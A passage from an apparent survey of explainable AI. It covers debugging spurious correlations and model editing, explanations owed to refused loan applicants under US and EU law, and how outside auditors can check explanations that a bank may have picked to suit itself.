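*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon disputed part of this result. It proposed another way to compare explanations from faulty and sound models, and argued that some methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. Newer work on images, sound and text mostly supports the narrower conclusion that engineers can find unknown faults if they use something other than a heat map of one input to decide where to look.

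*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links each prediction to regions of particular training images. Bacha and George report that this reveals small-patch shortcuts that ordinary attributions miss. The approach is promising because the evidence can come from a training image that contains the patch.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings used to train an emotion classifier. The explanations located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Explanations of a model trained on clean recordings also gave coughs some importance. The paper suggests that this may be correct, since a model that rarely encountered coughs in training could still react slightly to one. Some of the apparent false alarms in the X-ray experiments may also be correct, because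 a model could respond to a tag without changing its prediction.

For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose suspect surface patterns. The model is given training examples without their labels, and each pattern it proposes is written as a line of code that can be run on any text. A program then keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. In MNLI, one of the datasets used, a classifier must decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

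A classifier might ignore a pattern in its training data, such as a word associated with a particular label. One test uses a second language model to rewrite examples so that the pattern disappears but the relationship between the sentences stays the same. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern. BERT, a small language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same task, relied on six.

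Retraining the last layer on data balanced for the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test designed to defeat such shortcuts. In a separate task, judging whether reviews were favourable, none of the suspected patterns passed the rewriting test, and retraining against them anyway did not help. Most early suspicions can therefore be wrong without harming the model, as long as the rewriting test removes them before retraining. However, the method only covers faults that can be written in a line of code, and BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than current chatbots.

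A fault may also come from a particular stage of a model's training. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) estimates how much each stage contributed to a spurious correlation, such as one between blonde hair and gender in photographs, then retrains the model without the worst stages. An engineer can use such an explanation without knowing about the model's internal components.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

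In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's false belief is best repaired where the model stores it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

They located facts with causal tracing. Suppose the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" and gives it a probability of 0.923. The researcher adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. She then runs the noisy version again, but copies in the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carried the fact. The tracing effect is the size of the recovery:

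tracing effect = *p*(Seattle | noise, restored layers) − *p*(Seattle | noise).

Researchers traced 652 facts in a model and tried to replace each with a false one by editing different layers. They used several editing methods, including ROME, which changes the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a new answer. If the best place to edit a fact were the layer where it is stored, edits would have worked best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

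The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for a fact's location to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with a second model and dataset, and with other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tested erasing facts, strengthening them, and a task designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing effects explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

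Causal tracing identifies where a model carries a fact, while an editor needs to know where a change would best alter the output. Hase and colleagues therefore do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. An engineer could have a perfectly faithful account of where a fault arises and still choose a poor place to repair it.

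Later work suggests that knowing where a fact is stored may help with editing it if the location is more precise than a whole layer. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) locates facts in individual neurons. It reports more successful edits and fewer changes to similar but unrelated facts than other methods that locate first and then edit, with some loss of fluency.

A location can also go out of date. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), the components behind a skill may move as training continues, whereas factual knowledge mostly sits in parts of the network called MLPs and tends to stay there. The paper uses this to explain why targeting located components works better than targeting random ones in studies of unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model). Doing better than a random choice is an easier test than the one Hase and colleagues set, so the results are compatible.

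The component that contains a fault may also hold other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. Models that stored different kinds of knowledge more separately lost less of what they were meant to retain. An engineer planning a repair therefore needs to know where the fault is and what else uses that component.

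In all these studies, it is hard to establish where the knowledge is. *LACUNA* (2026) argues that grading one localisation method against another only measures whether they agree, and provides a testbed in which researchers have put the knowledge in known places.

### Removing features from a classifier

Internal explanations have led directly to a repair in at least one well-documented case. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender, and nothing in the data would have shown whether it had learned gender or profession.

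They used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activity into features, and estimated how setting each feature to zero would affect the classifier. This gave a circuit of 67 features. They then looked at the text that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted female-associated words. They disabled those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

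| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender only about 50% of the time. Removing the features brought the rate down to nearly that, and after retraining on the original biased data, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove.

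The repair worked even though the explanation was only approximate. The autoencoders failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the model's activity, and a person reading examples could have misjudged some features.

Locating the fault helped here but not with facts, probably in part because the search closely matched the repair. Marks and colleagues searched for features by estimating the effect of zeroing them, then repaired the classifier by zeroing them. This is probably not the full explanation, since Hase and colleagues also tried to match the search and the repair and gained little. Marks and colleagues also chose features by what the features seemed to mean, which causal tracing does not show.

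The experiment favoured the method in some ways. A person can read 67 features, but perhaps not the thousands that a larger model might need. The researchers also chose a dataset known for gender bias, which may have made the relevant features easier to spot, although they say the method doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, automated the procedure and scores a repair by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

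score = (*A*ₐ − *A*₀)/(*A*\* − *A*₀),

where *A*₀ is the accuracy before the repair, *A*ₐ the accuracy after it, and *A*\* the accuracy of a classifier trained without the spurious correlation. With the figures in the table, removing the features would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, and removing the neurons about 0.44. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses this test because an autoencoder can reproduce a model's activity faithfully without its features being useful for anything.

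Results on other tasks are less encouraging. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a wave of pessimism about sparse autoencoders and cites Farrell and colleagues, who studied their use in unlearning. They found that setting features to zero was ineffective, and that changing several at once had side effects at least as large as those of existing techniques.

### Testing the repair

Stumpf, Teso and Daly's *Explainability in Focus* reports the criteria that researchers drew up at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. For model improvement, the researchers want experimenters to compare people who improve the model with explanations to people who do so without them. A before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because a good engineer might have fixed the fault without an explanation.

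Their other main measures are whether the explanation is stable, faithful and understandable, whether its limits are clear, and whether it suggests an action. They consider end-user satisfaction less relevant to this use. They list faithfulness among both the primary and secondary measures, so the seminar does not seem to have settled how much it matters for debugging.

They illustrate the criteria with a model that grades tumours from 1 to 5 and confuses grades 2 and 3. Applied to the knee X-rays, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

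1. Decide which type of error to look for, such as a spurious correlation, missing data or wrong labels.
2. Divide the images into a training set, a validation set and a hidden test set, and train the model on the first.
3. Show the model's results on the validation set to two groups of engineers or doctors, only one of which also gets explanations, and ask for corrections.
4. Retrain the model with each group's corrections and compare the results on the hidden test set.
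5. Record whether the explanations were faithful and stable, to help work out what went wrong if they did not help.

The second step can easily go wrong if the engineer splits the hospital's images at random, because the test set will then contain the same tags as the training set, and a model that relies on them will pass. She needs images in which the tag doesn't match the disease, such as healthy knees with the tag and arthritic knees without it.

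Images that break a spurious correlation may be scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of repairing image classifiers when data are limited and the validation set contains the same strong correlation as the training set. Methods that used explanations generally beat those that did not, and the most consistent one added counterfactual images to the training data. But there were too few images that broke the correlation to reliably choose the best version of a repaired model. For example, if arthritis usually appears with a tag in the image, and only 10 of 1,000 validation images show arthritis without the tag, a single image changes the accuracy on that group by 10 percentage points. An automated tool that clusters heat maps to find the affected groups also performed poorly with complex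 features and severe imbalance.

An engineer can use approximate explanations to notice and locate a fault if she checks each lead against the model. She can also base a repair on one if the repaired model then passes a test on held-out data that separates a shortcut from the real signal and would reveal damage elsewhere. The test makes up for errors in the explanation, because a wrong account of the fault will usually lead to a repair that fails. If she can't get such data, perhaps because the fault appears only in circumstances she can't reproduce, she has to rely on the explanation itself, and it needs to be much more accurate.

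## Explanations given to people affected by a decision

A refused loan applicant cannot check an explanation the way an engineer can, because he has no copy of the model to test it on and usually gets only one letter. If the letter is wrong, he may never find out, so the lender has to do any checking before sending it.

Americans call this letter an adverse action notice. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its principal reasons or explain how to get them. Lawmakers and courts have expected these notices to state the true reasons, partly because a lender who has to give reasons may hesitate to refuse people for their race or sex. They have also expected the notices to help applicants spot mistakes in their files and see what to change before applying again.

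A notice can help someone understand a decision or find a mistake in it without helping them get a different result. Suppose a notice correctly gives "length of residence" as a reason because the model counted it against an applicant whose record shows two years at his address. If he has lived there for twelve years, the notice may help him find the error. But if the record is correct, all he can do is wait until he has lived there longer.

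The harm an error does also depends on which of the three purposes the explanation serves. An applicant looking for mistakes can treat each reason as a lead. If the letter makes him check an entry that hardly mattered, he loses an hour, but if it omits the entry that is wrong, he may stay refused. A false reason is much worse when the letter is meant to state the grounds for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a lender could give a harmless-looking reason when the real basis was a protected characteristic. An applicant who follows bad advice about what to change can waste months of effort or lose his car.

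### What American law requires

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name a true reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant will not understand why it matters.

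A notice can break this rule by accurately explaining something other than the lender's decision. Many lenders use a credit score calculated by another company, and a separate law requires them to disclose the key factors behind that score. Those factors do not count as the lender's own reasons. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns him down, the reasons have to come from the officer's review, because even a perfect explanation of the scoring model would give false reasons for the refusal.

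The standard is looser in other respects. The lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The regulation doesn't require a particular number of reasons or a particular way of choosing them, although the official interpretation states that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those whose total score was at or just above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

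Those two methods can disagree even for a simple model. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for each factor, and a refused applicant has 10 points for credit history and 15 for debt. Applicants around the pass mark average 20 for history and 30 for debt, so compared with them his larger shortfall is on debt (15 points, against 10 on history). All applicants average 35 for history and 32 for debt, so compared with them his larger shortfall is on history (25 points, against 17 on debt). A lender that gave only one reason could name either factor and comply. The law therefore requires lenders to name factors the model used, but leaves them some choice in how to rank those factors.

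### The withdrawn guidance and the 2026 rule

Machine-learning models made it harder to tell which factors a lender had used. For a few years, the CFPB's published position was that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) set out this position and stated that a lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence. In a footnote, the bureau wrote that methods such as LIME and SHAP only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

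The CFPB (2023) followed this with a circular on whether lenders that use AI may rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when none of the listed reasons fits. The regulation's commentary already bars lenders from ticking the closest reason.

The bureau withdrew 67 documents, including both circulars, on 12 May 2025 (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). In the notice of withdrawal, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the acting director said the bureau would issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. He added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

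The guidance was not binding, so withdrawing it did not change the Act, the regulation or the official interpretation. A lender that gives a false reason still breaks the law. But the bureau also announced that it was reducing its enforcement to what statute requires, and lenders no longer have the bureau's current view on how to validate an approximate explanation. Other federal regulators and the states could still act under their overlapping powers.

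In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. The GAO's review of the rule for Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), lists its subjects as disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The amendment did not remove the duty to give reasons, and the bureau's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists adverse action notices as a topic.

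The rule may nevertheless make accurate reasons more important. It removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than another, even if the lender didn't intend it. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. To prove that a lender did so, an applicant needs to know the actual basis of the decision, and the notice may be the only account of it they see.

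### When factors matter only together

A lender that wants to comply has to decide which of the model's inputs were the principal reasons. Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for this. It first groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference between their scores among the factors, using a version of Shapley values. The lender lists the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

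Shanklin and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example that uses the log-odds of default, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability that the applicant won't repay. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) add 4 to the log-odds, but only if the applicant has both. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3 by itself. Inquiries (other lenders' recent checks on the applicant's file) add 2.5.

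The Shapley calculation averages over every order in which the factors can be added. The short history adds nothing in the half of the orders where it comes before the high utilisation, and the whole 4 in the half where it comes after. Its average is therefore 2, and so is that of utilisation.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
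| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. Suppose the reference applicant's log-odds of default are −8, this applicant's are 1.5, and the bank refuses anyone above −2, which is a 12% chance of default. If the bank had recorded only his utilisation wrongly, correcting it would bring him down to −2.5 and get him the loan, but the notice would have given him no reason to check that entry. Correcting only the delinquency would leave him at −1.5, and correcting only the inquiries would leave him at −1, so he would still be refused.

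Using the right-hand column instead would create other problems. It counts the joint effect twice, so its entries add up to 13.5, while the applicant is only 9.5 above the reference. Shanklin and colleagues also give a case in which it fails completely. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if either of two factors is present, say a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and the applicant has both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. Correcting one factor at a time therefore gives both of them zero, and a notice based on those figures would leave out what may be the main reason for the refusal. The Shapley calculation gives them 2 each.

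Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who ranks by Shapley shares has to explain why dividing up the score should decide what the applicant is told. They do not offer a replacement for these two rules.

A lender could instead search for the smallest sets of factors whose correction would reverse the refusal. With the bank's cut-off of −2, the three such sets are the credit history alone, the utilisation alone, and the delinquency and inquiries together. If the bankruptcy and the judgment had caused the refusal, they would appear as a pair. This method seems the best basis for a notice meant to help people find mistakes, since naming an entry that turns out to be correct does them little harm. However, it does not rank the reasons, and a model with many inputs could have hundreds of these sets. The three sets in the example include all four factors, which just fits the advice to give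 no more than four reasons.

These problems don't arise with an ordinary scorecard, where each factor adds its own points regardless of the others. A factor's Shapley share then equals the effect of correcting it alone, so the two columns of the table are identical. The methods in the official interpretation also compare an applicant's points factor by factor, so they suit scorecards best. This is a practical argument for Rudin's view that lenders should use a model people can read when it predicts as well as an opaque one.

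The choice of reference applicant is easier to settle. Nair and colleagues illustrated their procedure with someone at a favourable level, the 75th percentile, on every input. Suppose such a person has a credit history of 15 years, while the refused applicant and people who barely qualify all have about six. The comparison could produce "short credit history" as a reason even though six years is enough for approval. Someone close to the cut-off, which the procedure also allows, is a better reference because the notice should identify where the applicant fell short of the standard for approval.

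### Advice that is true of the model and still fails

An applicant who finds no mistake in his file will want to know what to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) made counterfactual explanations popular for this purpose in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their method searches for an altered application *x*′ that makes the following quantity small:

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

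Here *f* is the model, *x* is the original application and *y*′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises altered applications that miss that output, and the second penalises them for their distance from the original. The weight *λ* sets how much the first term counts, and the search raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y*′.

The formula for finding a counterfactual explanation uses only the model and the distance between two rows of data, so its answer can be exactly right about the model but useless to the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) lists some of the reasons. A change in a recorded value may not correspond to anything a person can do, and the model may change before the applicant applies again.

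An illustrative case shows how this happens. Suppose the bank's model computes, in thousands of pounds,

score = income + 2.5 × savings − 2 × debt,

and approves any applicant who scores at least 55. The refused applicant has an income of 30, savings of 10 and a debt of 7.5, so he scores 30 + 25 − 15 = 40. The bank can truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan without the debt, since his score would then have been 55. It can also tell him that he would have got it with an income of £45,000.

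He takes the first piece of advice and pays off the debt from his savings. This leaves him with no debt and £2,500 in savings, so his score is 30 + 6.25 = 36.25, which is further from approval than before. The bank's statement was based on the debt disappearing while his savings stayed the same, but his savings were the only money he could use to pay the debt.

The statement about income, by contrast, overstates how much he needs. If he saves a fifth of any extra income over the next year, a rise of £10,000 also adds £2,000 to his savings. His score becomes 40 + 30 − 15 = 55, so an income of £40,000 is enough. An applicant who believed he needed £45,000 might have given up.

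*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) therefore proposed searching for actions instead of altered applications. Its method uses a causal model, which describes how changing one feature affects the others, to work out what the whole application would look like after each possible action. It then recommends the action that leads to approval with the least effort. For the applicant above, it would rule out paying off the debt from savings and recommend the £10,000 rise.

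A suitable causal model is hard to obtain. The bank's records may show that people with higher incomes have more savings, but not whether this applicant would save a fifth of a pay rise or spend it all. He might also be able to get the loan by paying off the debt from his wages and leaving his savings alone. He knows these things better than the bank does, so if the bank is willing to offer a form that lets him enter a plan and see the resulting score, the form could be more reliable than advice based on the average customer.

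Even a plan that allows for all this can fail if the bank changes its model. If the bank retrains it during the year and raises the pass mark to 58, it will refuse the applicant again when he returns with an income of £40,000 and a score of 55, even though its advice was correct when he got it. A bank could solve this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, such as twelve months, but it would bear the cost if the old model had been too generous.

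Applicants who follow the advice can give the bank a reason to retrain its model. If many of them borrow from relatives for a week to make their savings look larger, savings will predict repayment less well, and the next version of the model will probably give savings less weight. People who built up their savings honestly would lose out too.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan raise other problems that the example does not show. The distance between two applications doesn't measure effort, because an extra £5,000 of income may be easy for one person and impossible for another. A change that helps with a loan may harm someone elsewhere, as when a parent who works longer hours loses a childcare benefit. With some models, improvement doesn't consistently help. If a model approves applicants at £45,000 but refuses similar ones at £50,000, a person who exceeds the recommended income could still be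 turned down.

These problems also affect ordinary notices, because people read the listed reasons as things to fix. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025) examines lending models and the common practice of giving applicants the features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores. It finds that this can produce "reasons without recourse", features that the applicant cannot use to change the outcome.

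They suggest choosing features by responsiveness, which is the chance that a person can get the desired outcome by changing that feature. It is calculated as the share of his possible changes to the feature that would lead to approval, allowing for their effects on other features. Suppose the applicant's income could rise by £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £12,000. Given his saving habits, only rises of £10,000 or more would get him the loan, so the responsiveness of income is 3/12, or 25%. If he can repay debt only from savings, the responsiveness of debt is zero, because every pound he repays lowers his score.

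This measure can show that an applicant has no way to get approved by changing any one feature, which an attribution cannot show. Telling him so is better than giving him four things to work on. But the measure would be a poor way to choose the reasons in an adverse action notice. A ten-year-old bankruptcy has a responsiveness of zero, but the lender still has to disclose it if it was a principal reason for the decision. A lender that wants to give both reasons and advice should put them under separate headings.

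Faithfulness is therefore only one part of the standard for recourse. Suppose an explanation is certain to be right about the model. If there is an 80% chance that the applicant can make the change, an 80% chance that doing so won't worsen another entry, and a 90% chance that the bank will still be using the same model, then the advice has about a 58% chance of working (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9), assuming the chances are independent. Since the explanation is already faithful, the bank would have to learn more about the applicant or keep its model stable to raise that figure.

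### The right to an explanation in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person subject to a fully automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what this phrase required, until the Court of Justice ruled on it in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

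The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither the mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

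A partial account of the model's behaviour can therefore pass the legal test even when the formula itself, the most faithful explanation possible, fails it. This fits the court's aim of letting people challenge automated decisions. But the court's suggestion has the same weakness as correcting one factor at a time. Someone with both a bankruptcy and a court judgment could truthfully be told that removing either one alone would have made no difference, and would conclude that neither mattered.

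Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the affected person may see.

The European right differs from the American one in who has to explain and how much. An American lender must give reasons for its own refusal, even if a person made the decision, but it may list the factors without saying how they affected the result. In the Austrian case, the firm that had calculated the score had to explain it, and only if the customer asked. The customer could then expect to learn how the data had affected the result.

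Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in it, and of the decision's main elements, if the system belongs to one of the Act's listed high-risk areas. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* lists eight such areas, including employment, education and access to essential services such as loans. The right covers all of them except critical infrastructure. Unlike the GDPR provision, it is not limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help an applicant whom a loan officer refused on a model's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

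The Act does not specify how faithful the explanation must be or what method should produce it, and Krutský and colleagues report that scholars dispute whether it requires explainable-AI methods at all. In their chart for choosing a method, the affected person's purpose is to understand how to change the decision, and the recommended explanation is easy to understand and suggests actions. They consider faithfulness essential in every use and call an unfaithful explanation "useless at best, and possibly harmful". Their chart is a reasonable starting point, but they treat a suggested action as one that would change the model's output. The explanation given to the applicant who emptied his savings met their criteria, since it was faithful, simple and suggested an action.

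It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. The Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have moved. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the rules for classing them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. Until December 2027, the GDPR is therefore a safer basis for a refused applicant's request.

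## Explanations used by outside auditors

Outside auditors usually get their explanations from the company they are investigating, which can choose what to show them. Unlike the bank's engineer, they can't assume that errors in those explanations are accidental.

The average accuracy of explanation methods is a poor guide when the company being audited chooses the method. Suppose a bank's model marks applicants down for living in a certain district, and each reasonable way of explaining a refusal has a 90% chance of naming the district. If the bank picks a method without looking at the results, the auditor will probably learn about the district. If it tries 20 methods first, the chance that at least one leaves the district out is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming the methods err independently. Real methods tend to share some mistakes, which would lower the figure, but a bank can also try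 more than 20. The auditor therefore has to check the explanation against the model and make sure the bank didn't pick it from many.

### Why an applicant cannot refute the bank's choice

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations such as LIME scores, SHAP scores and counterfactuals cannot do what lawmakers want from them when the two sides have opposing interests. They wrote while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. They have no objection to these methods where everyone wants the same thing, as in debugging or scientific research. Their main example of an adversarial context is a refused loan, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

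1. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. A false explanation is no good for any of these.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Explanation software sees only such things as how far the applicant is from the cut-off and how the score changes nearby, and there are many sensible ways to summarise them.
3. The provider decides which summary comes out, because it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and the model.
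4. No objective standard favours one sensible choice over another, so neither the applicant nor a judge can show that the provider chose wrongly.
5. A provider with an interest in the outcome will choose an explanation that is hard to contest.
6. Anyone with enough access to check the explanation could test the model directly instead.

They conclude that in adversarial contexts these explanations are either trivial or harmful, and that the harm comes from making an unjustified decision look objective.

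They also explain why the bank's position differs from a human expert's. People come to trust an expert whose reasons keep turning out to be right, and she has a motive to be truthful because she could lose that trust by lying. A refused applicant gets one letter and may never deal with the bank again.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that attribution methods can be manipulated. But a bank may not need to manipulate them if it can choose among honest results.

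### How much room there is to choose

Bordt and colleagues tested this on several small public datasets.

| What they varied | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | American census records, 12 features; one model, 87% accurate | For the same person, SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while a method that uses counterfactuals gave the most to capital gains |
| Choice of counterfactual | German credit records, 20 features | More than 100 different counterfactuals for each person |
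| Model | German credit records; boosted trees (76% accurate) and logistic regression (74%) | For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression |
| Model | Diabetes records, 10 features; linear regression (71%) and a random forest (74%) | The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even where they agreed |
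| Model | Breast cancer records, 30 features; linear regression and a random forest with similar error rates | The regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, and the forest had none |
| Training labels | Breast cancer records; linear regression | SHAP charts for a model with 96% accuracy looked much like those for one trained on random labels, with 36% accuracy |

As with the heat maps for mislabelled images, the last result doesn't have to mean SHAP was unfaithful. An auditor who wants to know whether a model works should look at its error rate.

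A SHAP explanation also depends on the reference data. In an invented dataset with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues compared one person first with her own group and then with everyone. Changing the comparison moved nearly all the SHAP credit from one feature to the other.

The bank could use the same effect to hide the district's influence. Suppose an applicant's score is his income in thousands of pounds, plus 10 points if he lives in the richer half of town. A refused applicant earns £30,000 and lives in the poorer half. Applicants are split evenly between the two halves, and their average income is £32,000 in the poorer half and £35,000 across the town. If the bank compares him with all applicants, interventional SHAP gives −5 points to his income and −5 to his district. If it compares him only with applicants from his own half, the method gives −2 to income and 0 to district.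 Both calculations are correct, but an auditor shown only the second would conclude that his address made no difference.

The counterfactual results seem the strongest of these, because each of the 100 or more statements is true and the bank still has to pick a few. The attribution results are weaker because they are mostly charts for individual people, which show that methods can disagree but not how often. Nobody in the study played a bank with something to hide or an applicant contesting a decision. The experiments therefore did not test whether providers will exploit their choice of explanations, though that is a reasonable inference from their incentives.

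Some of the disagreement also arises because the methods measure different aspects of a model. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it is their point, since the provider decides which aspect counts. That reply holds only as long as the provider makes that decision.

### Fixing the method before anyone sees the results

A regulator could take most of the choices away from the bank by naming the explanation method, its settings and the reference data in advance. An auditor could then check the bank's explanations even though no single explanation is uniquely correct. Accountants have several defensible ways to spread the cost of a machine over its life, and auditors can still check a company's accounts because published rules limit the options and make it hard to switch between them. If the regulator requires the bank to compare every applicant with all applicants, the explanation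 has to include the −5 for the district.

The fourth step of the argument then mostly fails, because the applicant now has to show only that the bank broke the rule, not that its choice was unreasonable.

A fixed method could still be a bad one. If a bank's model uses the applicant's usual supermarket instead of his district, a test that covers only the district will find no problem there or at any other bank that does the same. Shanklin and colleagues' three choices (comparisons, assessment and aggregation) are a useful list of what a fixed method must specify. The auditor should also pick the cases.

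The bank would still choose the model, which is important because it could train ten models of similar accuracy and use the one with the most flattering explanations. This would worry an auditor less than letting the bank pick the explanation, because the bank has to accept the consequences of using the model it picks.

If the district really has no effect on any application, applicants are better off. The danger is a model that behaves well only on the inputs that the explanation method uses. As Bordt and colleagues point out, many methods feed the model combinations of features that no real applicant has, and a provider can change the model's answers to those combinations without changing any real decision. A rule on explanations therefore has to require that they use only realistic applications, or the auditor has to test the model herself.

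### What the auditor can do with access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The first two columns below follow this scheme, and the third applies it to the bank's explanations.

| Access | What the auditor gets | How it helps her check an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The output for any input she submits | She can change a named factor and see whether the decision changes |
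| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | She can detect effects too small to change the decision |
| White-box | The model's weights and activations, and the ability to train it further | She can run her own explanation methods and study the internal steps |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results | She can trace a fault to its source and look for explanations that the bank tried and dropped |

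White-box access is the most useful for checking whether an explanation is true, but it won't show whether the bank tried 20 explanation methods and kept one. To rule that out, the auditor needs the bank's records or a rule that fixed the method beforehand.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can't rule out a fault, because nobody can try every input. A model may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have a biased way of reaching its decisions. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Rare faults are hard to find even if the developer doesn't do this. If a fault affects one application in 10,000, an auditor who submits 3,000 random applications has a 74% chance of missing it.

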